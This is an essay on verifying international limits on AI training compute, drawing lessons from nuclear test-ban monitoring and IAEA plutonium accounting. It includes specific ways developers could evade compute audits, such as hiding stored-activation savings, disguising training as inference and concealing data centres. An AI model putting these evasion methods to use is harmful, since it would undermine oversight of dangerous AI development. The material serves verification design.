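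The Americans used a method called CORRTEX to measure the yield of nuclear tests. Technicians drilled a second hole beside the one that held the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up and shortened its working length. Instruments at the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened, and scientists calculated the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. For tests above 50 kilotons, the claimed uncertainty was a factor of 1.3. Seismologists could then compare the CORRTEX result with their own recordings of the same explosion and correct their estimates for other tests at the site.

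The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), reported that on-site measurements, better geological knowledge and new methods of analysis had lowered American estimates of the yields of past and current Soviet tests. The committee could now rule out a major violation, but it still could not tell whether the Soviet Union had always complied or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times. It also expected that future tests slightly over the limit might not be detected with certainty, but American experts could think of no reason why the Soviet Union would conduct them.

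In June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new protocols that gave each side the right to measure the shock wave of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. Each side could also send inspectors to the site of weapon tests above 35 kilotons. The treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after the first was signed.

Starting inspections at 35 kilotons made it much harder to cheat on the 150-kiloton limit. A country that wanted to test 300 kilotons in secret now had to make the explosion look like one of about 35. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought this would require an enormous underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves, which would take years to dig and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Regulators could do the same for compute by starting audits at the same fraction of the European threshold, or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.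 A developer trying to avoid scrutiny would then have to hide more than three quarters of its total, instead of shaving off 10 percent. In both cases, the weakness is that checks depend on a declared plan. The committee also acknowledged that the 35- and 50-kiloton levels would be harder to monitor than the limit itself.

The precision that American officials required also changed during the dispute. In 1974 they considered a factor of two in yield estimates acceptable at the 90 percent confidence level, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 at the 95 percent level used later. By 1987 they wanted a factor of 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted a widespread belief that they had chosen this figure because CORRTEX could achieve it. Seismologists expected to reach the same precision at a calibrated site without sending foreign staff to every test. An AI regulator could make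 a similar mistake by requiring the precision of the newest monitoring device without first asking how much an error near the threshold matters.

### Slight, unintended breaches

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a country could plan a lawful test and accidentally exceed the limit. Soviet negotiators raised this problem in the spring of 1974, and the two sides later agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. Such breaches would still be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the understanding in full.

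The understanding covered errors in predicting a yield, not errors in measuring it from abroad. A foreign government still had to decide whether a high reading came from measurement error, an accident or a deliberate breach. But the understanding gave it a way to handle an ambiguous reading without accusing the other side of cheating.

AI developers have less need of such an allowance because they can track compute during training and stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas nobody can stop a nuclear explosion at 149 kilotons. An accidental breach would usually come from a counting mistake or a misunderstanding about what counts. A right to consultations would still be useful in a treaty with a compute cap, because two governments could use the same logs and disagree about whether a run had exceeded the cap.

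### A ban at zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It had not entered into force when *Security Index* published *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). Under a total ban, seismologists have to detect very small explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes and mining blasts. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for an International Monitoring System for this purpose. Seismologists no longer have to decide whether an explosion was 140 or 160 kilotons, because both are illegal.

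Detecting a small explosion can be surprisingly easy. In 1985 instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet test of 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the background noise. But a country that wants to hide a test can set it off in a large cavity, which can weaken the low-frequency waves by a factor of 70. It can also explode a bomb during a large mining blast. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged the prospects as follows:

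| Yield | Prospects for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | High confidence, even with stations only outside the country |
| From 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Possible with stations inside the country and strict rules on large chemical explosions |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | No convincing evidence that seismologists could identify muffled tests |

In *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a conference paper from the 1980s, researchers at Livermore called a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology could rule out very small tests. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article in *Science* from the same laboratory, concluded that even a large seismic network inside the country could not guarantee that every explosion would be identified.

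This objection is strong only if "verifiable" means certain to catch every breach. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a total ban could be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the harm from tests too small to identify. The same standard would suit a halt on AI development. Inspectors would have to find only the forbidden runs large enough to matter. Which runs are large enough is harder to judge for AI, because better algorithms make small runs more useful over time.

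The agency also outlined a gradual approach, in which the two countries could have started with a limit of 10 kilotons while building a network designed to monitor tests as small as 1 or 2 kilotons, then lowered the limit once they knew how well the network worked. A compute treaty could likewise set up a registry and inspections before lowering the cap to its final level.

A total ban also needs a definition of zero. The 1996 treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and states have disagreed about whether zero allows experiments that release a tiny amount of nuclear energy. A ban on "AI development" would similarly need to specify whether it covered a student's small model or a minor update to an old one. MIRI's proposed treaty largely avoids this problem by setting numerical limits, but compliance with those limits has to be measured.

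### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency judges how large a loss matters using the "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

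At a plant that processes plutonium in bulk, operators and inspectors compare what should be there with what they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a perfectly measured plant with no losses, the result would be zero. In practice, plutonium moves through the plant as solutions and powders, some sticks to pipes and equipment, and every measurement has an error. The table shows what an error of 1 percent of a year's throughput would mean.

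| Plutonium handled in a year | 1% error | Significant quantities | Error equal to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 1 | 1% |
| 2 tonnes | 20 kg | 2.5 | 0.4% |
| 8 tonnes | 80 kg | 10 | 0.1% |

The loss of enough plutonium for several bombs could therefore go undetected even with measurements that would be excellent for most industrial purposes. If the error were reduced to 8 kilograms, a real loss of 8 kilograms would still look like an ordinary fluctuation. For a 95 percent chance of detecting such a loss, with false alarms in 5 percent of cases, the standard error would have to be about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 percent of the plutonium handled by a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year.

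More frequent checks help detect a sudden theft. If the same plant closed its accounts every month, it would handle about 667 kilograms in each period, and a 1 percent error would be 6.7 kilograms. But an operator could take 0.7 kilograms a month and collect 8 kilograms in a year without causing an unusual result in any single month. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion. Over the year, the monthly errors would add up to about 23 kilograms if they were independent, or 80 if the same faulty instrument caused all of them.

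A yearly balance might also reveal a loss long after the plutonium has been made into bomb components. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could make the components from pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks.

IAEA inspectors therefore supplement accounting by sealing containers, installing surveillance equipment, taking environmental samples and checking that a plant's design matches its description. They have to watch for tricks such as borrowing material from another plant during an inspection or replacing fuel with dummies. An owner of AI chips could likewise move chips between sites, which is one reason to inspect several sites at the same time.

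Even perfect accounts at declared plants cannot show that a state has no secret ones. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were found in some states, the agency began to look at each country's nuclear programme as a whole. It now tries to verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. To support this, its board approved a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access. A compute treaty that checked only declared data centres would likewise be unable to rule out secret ones.

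### Differences between nuclear material and compute

A nuclear test is a single event that lasts a fraction of a second, and stations in many countries can record it without the tester's permission. The compute total for a training run is a sum of operations over weeks or months, and distant instruments can measure little of that work.

The test limit also applied to each explosion separately, so a country could lawfully conduct ten tests of 150 kilotons. But ten training runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each can together produce one model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute inspector therefore has to know which runs contributed to the same model, a problem that test-ban monitors did not have.

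Plutonium accounting is closer to this task because it follows amounts over time, but chips are much easier to count. They are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas some plutonium gets stuck in a plant's pipes. In principle, an inspector could count 100,000 chips without error. However, plutonium diverted to a bomb is missing from the plant, while a chip used in a forbidden run is still in its rack and can start lawful work the next day. A full count therefore shows that no chips have been removed, but not how they were used. Inspectors would also have to account for the chips' time, and as with plutonium, a small percentage error there can hide a forbidden amount.

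Calibration methods from nuclear test monitoring would carry over well to AI training. Inspectors could run a known workload on a developer's cluster, compare its operation count with the readings from power meters and counters, and use the result to correct later estimates. They would have to recalibrate more often than at a nuclear test site, where the geology changes so slowly that one set of calibration tests can remain useful for decades. A cluster can get new chips, number formats and software within a year or two, and inspectors would have to repeat the calibration each time.

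A 150-kiloton explosion releases as much energy today as it did in 1974, but as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If these improvements continue to have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP three years from now will be about as capable as one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP today. Legislators will probably want to change compute thresholds and counting rules much more often than the two governments changed the test limit. Developers' old records will be useful only if they contain enough detail to recalculate the totals under the new rules.

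## A calculation: how much precision a threshold and a halt each need

How precisely an inspector has to measure depends on how much compute a rule forbids and how much the chips can perform. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about that of an H100. If they work all year at a utilisation of 40 percent, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP

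The table shows how much of that an undeclared run would take up.

| Undeclared run (FLOP) | Share of the year's compute | Chips needed for a full year | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 7.9% | 7,930 | 29 days |
| 10^25 | 0.79% | 793 | 2.9 days |
| 10^24 | 0.079% | 79 | 7 hours |

At 60 percent utilisation, the run would need a third fewer chips. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers as well would halve the remaining chip count.

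The share also depends on how many chips the inspector is watching. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If all of them were as fast as an H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use 0.004 percent of the world's yearly compute, but it would still need the same 793 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, argues for this reason that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

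### What an accounting error could hide

The European Commission's 30 percent tolerance applies to the total for one declared model, so the permitted error grows with that model's training compute. In a search for undeclared runs, the error grows with all the computing the data centre did. An error of 30 percent in this cluster's yearly total would be 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to hide almost four training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

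For the 95 percent chance of detection used in the plutonium example, the standard error has to be less than a third of the run's size. That limit is 2.4 percent of the year's compute for a run of 10^26, 0.24 percent for 10^25 and 0.024 percent for 10^24.

Random errors in the instruments are not the main difficulty, because they mostly cancel out in the total. If each chip had its own meter and each meter was off by 5 percent independently of the others, the total would be off by only about 0.016 percent. Shared errors, such as a wrong utilisation figure, would not cancel out.

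Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator could account for enough of its chip-hours to argue that too few remain for a violation. They warn that recomputed activations leave a gap in this argument. Suppose the operator declares that its training recomputes the whole forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations for every six the model requires. If it secretly stores the activations instead, a quarter of the declared operations become available for other work, which for this cluster is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

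Utilisation causes a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a possible range of below 1 percent to about 90 percent, and suggests that inspectors assume the highest value the operator could realistically have reached. If they assume 50 percent and an honest operator reaches only 40, the declared work explains only 80 percent of the chip-hours, and the rest looks like enough for two and a half runs of 10^26 operations. If they assume 40 percent and the operator secretly reaches 50, it can finish the declared work early, with a fifth of its chip-hours left over. The inspectors could help honest operators reach the assumed utilisation, though this would mean sharing technology with a rival.

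Power readings are not precise enough either. In the best case that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated, undeclared work equal to 5.9 percent of a machine's capacity could go undetected, or 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year for this cluster at peak speed. When Meta trained Llama 3, ordinary temperature changes over the day made throughput vary by 1 to 2 percent, more than ten times the share of capacity needed to hide a run of 10^24 FLOP.

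### A limit on chips instead of a meter

Sixteen of the same chips perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. They would need five years to reach 10^24, 50 years to reach 10^25 and about 500 to reach 10^26. MIRI gives a shorter time of 730 days for 10^24 because it assumes 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation. Even at 100 percent utilisation, 16 H100s training in 8-bit would need a year to reach 10^24.

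An inspector who is sure that a group has only 16 chips therefore doesn't need to measure what those chips do. By the same worst-case calculation, 160 chips could not pass 10^25 within a year, and 1,600 could not pass 10^26. A higher cap could come with a looser hardware limit, which would be easier to enforce.

But a hardware limit works only if the inspector also knows that the group is not working with others. Using distributed training, five groups of 16 chips could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, before any loss of efficiency, and 50 groups could perform 10^25. The limit also needs a deadline, because a developer can let a run continue for several years.

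Better algorithms also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to keep the same capability out of reach. This is why their treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training.

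### Why MIRI chose such low numbers

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, so MIRI had to guess. Scaling laws offer little help because they forecast how well a model will predict the next token, and nobody can reliably convert that into abilities such as carrying out AI research. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly.

Given this uncertainty, MIRI argues for caution, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It also thought the danger might be near. When it published its reasons, AI companies had started to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

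MIRI expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match one that used between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the earlier algorithms, a range that includes DeepSeek-R1. MIRI thought that recent progress had been faster than that, so this allowance for progress may be too small. It describes the 10^24 limit as a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the treaty starts.

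The lower limits have more practical reasons behind them:

- **10^23 FLOP for post-training older models.** In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and many were available for download. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to prevent large modifications.
- **10^22 FLOP for monitoring.** This takes about a week on 16 H100s by MIRI's assumptions, so hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. Models of that size had so far seemed harmless.
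- **16 H100s for registration.** These cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals owned that many. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though Scher and colleagues think it might have to drop to eight.

Higher limits would be easier to monitor, which is a reason to favour them, but MIRI acknowledges that it gave this little weight. A commenter on MIRI's article objected that enforcement should be a central consideration. One H100 can perform 10^20 FLOP in little more than a day, so if that were enough for a superintelligence, no inspector could enforce a limit that low, and governments would need a plan that didn't depend on it. This is a fair objection to relying on compute limits forever, but it is weaker against a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is 10,000 times higher. Even so, the rule on 16 chips is already close to unenforceable by inspectors.

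### Four regimes compared

The measurement needed depends on whether the threshold is 10^26 or 10^24 and whether the data centres are running or switched off. The table compares the four combinations, using the cluster of 100,000 chips.

| Regime | What someone has to measure | Precision needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 | The total for each declared model | About 30%; a factor of two is tolerable if the regulator can ask questions | A missing or unnecessary report |
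| Cap near the frontier, at 10^27 | The total for each declared model, and the use of the largest clusters | A few percent for runs close to the cap; tens of percent for undeclared runs | A developer loses a lawful model or gains an unfair lead |
| Cap at 10^24, with large clusters still serving users | What almost every chip is doing | Better than 0.08% of the cluster's yearly work | A forbidden model, or the shutdown of a lawful service |
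| Halt, with large clusters switched off | Whether known chips have power, and whether there are others | Yes or no at known sites; a few dozen chips elsewhere | A forbidden model; lawful services are lost even without a mistake |

Koopmanschap and Barten list two plans that would set a cap near the frontier, forbidding training above 10^27 FLOP and requiring a licence from 10^25. A secret run of 10^27 would occupy 79 percent of the example cluster for a year, which even rough measurements should detect. Declared runs just below the cap would be harder to judge. MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP implies about $1 billion for 10^27. Each percent of measurement error would therefore be worth around $10 million of training, giving developers good reason to dispute even small differences.

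The third regime needs by far the most precise accounting, because the cluster can lawfully answer users' questions all year and seven hours of its time are enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart propose allowing only slow connections between groups of chips, which is meant to make such a run impractical instead of measuring it. Whether this works depends on the size of the groups. In their example a group has 128 chips, which at 40 percent utilisation perform 10^24 FLOP on their own in about seven and a half months. They would need 62 years to reach a cap of 10^26. The method therefore suits a high cap much better than a low one. For MIRI's limit, the groups would have to be far smaller or the inspectors would need other evidence as well.

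Switching the cluster off removes this problem. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 100 megawatts, and the 79 chips needed to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year draw about 79 kilowatts. That is 0.08 percent of a working cluster's load, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, but it is easy to notice in a cluster that should be drawing no power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the one reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

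MIRI's treaty would combine the last two regimes. Existing models could keep serving users, but if inspectors could not confirm what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors verify that they stayed off. The required precision would depend on how much lawful use governments wanted to preserve. A limit on how many chips each country may own would be similarly easy to check at known sites, because inspectors would only have to count the chips.

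### Does a threshold need more precision than a halt?

The main argument for greater precision at a threshold is that lawful and unlawful runs can be nearly identical. The example cluster reaches 9 × 10^25 FLOP after 26 days and 1.1 × 10^26 after 32, and in California the developer has duties only if it does the longer run. A halt at 10^24 would plainly forbid both runs.

Developers also have a reason to stop just short of the threshold. A company that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can cut its run by 10 percent and avoid the legal duties with little loss of quality. If many companies do this, more models will be too close to the threshold to classify with confidence than if training runs were spread evenly. A halt with a limit of 10^24 FLOP creates the same incentive, but a company that stays just under that limit gives up almost all of the compute that a frontier model needs.

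Disagreement over what to count can matter more than measurement error. Epoch AI, in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Other uses of compute, some of which the rules leave out, have since become more important. Generating synthetic data for the model phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. Including or omitting that quarter changes the total more than a 5 percent meter error would. Erben and colleagues add that every definition encourages developers to design training methods that comply technically while avoiding the definition's purpose. Better instruments would not solve either problem, so these are arguments for clearer rules more than for greater precision.

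Supporters of reporting thresholds can answer the other two points well, because they want only a first filter. Heim and Koessler consider the exact method of measurement unimportant because the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, an error of 30 percent changes the date on which a growing series of models crosses the threshold by about ten weeks, and a factor of two changes it by six months. This argument is convincing for developers at the frontier, but it doesn't apply to a company that intends to stay just below the threshold for years.

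The Commission's remedy for that company is its power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This reduces what a developer gains by stopping just short of the threshold, provided that the regulator tests enough models to notice. Erben and colleagues conclude that classification by compute need not be perfect. The same power would be of little use under a cap, which aims to prevent the training itself.

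A cap can include a safety margin instead. If negotiators want no model above 2 × 10^26 FLOP and can measure to within a factor of two, they can set the cap at 10^26. Any run they measure as lawful will then actually be below 2 × 10^26. Developers could lose up to half of the compute they might safely have used, or about six months of growth at the current rate. Developers and inspectors would still argue about runs close to 10^26, but a wrong decision would no longer allow a run above 2 × 10^26.

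The added danger of a slightly larger run depends on how the developer uses the extra compute. Adding 10 percent more pre-training changes a model very little, but reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems step by step, can have a much larger effect. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it with less than 10 percent additional compute. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77 percent, although some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. A regulator would therefore learn more by asking how a developer used the last 10 percent of compute than by measuring the total to within 1 percent.

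These replies show that a reporting threshold can work with errors of 30 percent or more. They are less successful for a cap near the frontier, where a developer can lose an entire model because of a finding, and the regulator must be able to defend that finding.

### What a halt still has to define and find

A halt avoids most arguments about whether a run was slightly too large, but it needs a definition of what people may still do. The exceptions in MIRI's treaty are one difficulty, because inspectors cannot tell from an operation count whether a large medical model is also a good general-purpose one. They would have to test the model or examine its data. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, they would read the training code and check that it used only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and would need refining to clearly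 exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers.

The treaty would also measure compute in a different unit from the EU AI Act, counting either total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run in a number format longer than 16 bits could therefore have a larger total under the treaty, and existing records might have to be recalculated.

If some large clusters keep running, inspectors also have to show that those clusters are not being used for training. Scher and Thiergart note that a developer might disguise training as inference by making it, for example, 20 percent slower. On the example cluster, that would lengthen a run of 10^24 operations from seven hours to less than nine, a delay that any serious violator would accept. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors briefly read the code while recording the chips' power draw, then check that later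 power readings match. This check would be harder to evade, but governments may regard the code as a state secret.

The task becomes harder if existing models are dangerous to run. MIRI's treaty focuses on training partly on the assumption that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. That assumption weakens as AI systems become able to do more research, and inspectors would then also have to check what the permitted models were working on.

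Hidden data centres are the largest remaining difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre can get before outsiders can no longer find it, and concluded that detection is the first part of enforcement to fail as a limit falls. The table combines their descriptions with the speed and utilisation assumed above.

| Chips at a hidden site | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 | Appearance from outside |
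|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 29 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 months | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can therefore help enforce a cap of 10^27, since a site of 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach it. They are much less useful for a limit of 10^24. The boundary of 10,000 chips rests mainly on one experiment with a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s use, and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the experiment also assumed that nobody was trying to hide the buildings.

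Someone deliberately concealing a site could hide a much larger one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a secret underwater installation equivalent to 100,000 H100s is technically possible, though only under demanding conditions. The best chance of detecting it would be during construction, by watching the few factories that make large pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and builders could disguise the digging as mining or other civil works.

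Tracking new chips from the factory would make the search much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes directly to a monitored site, inspectors have to find the hidden stock only once, when the treaty begins. They estimate that around a million existing chips might remain unaccounted for after investigators traced the rest to their owners. If these were as fast as H100s and ran at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for more than 100 runs of 10^26 FLOP or 12,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP.
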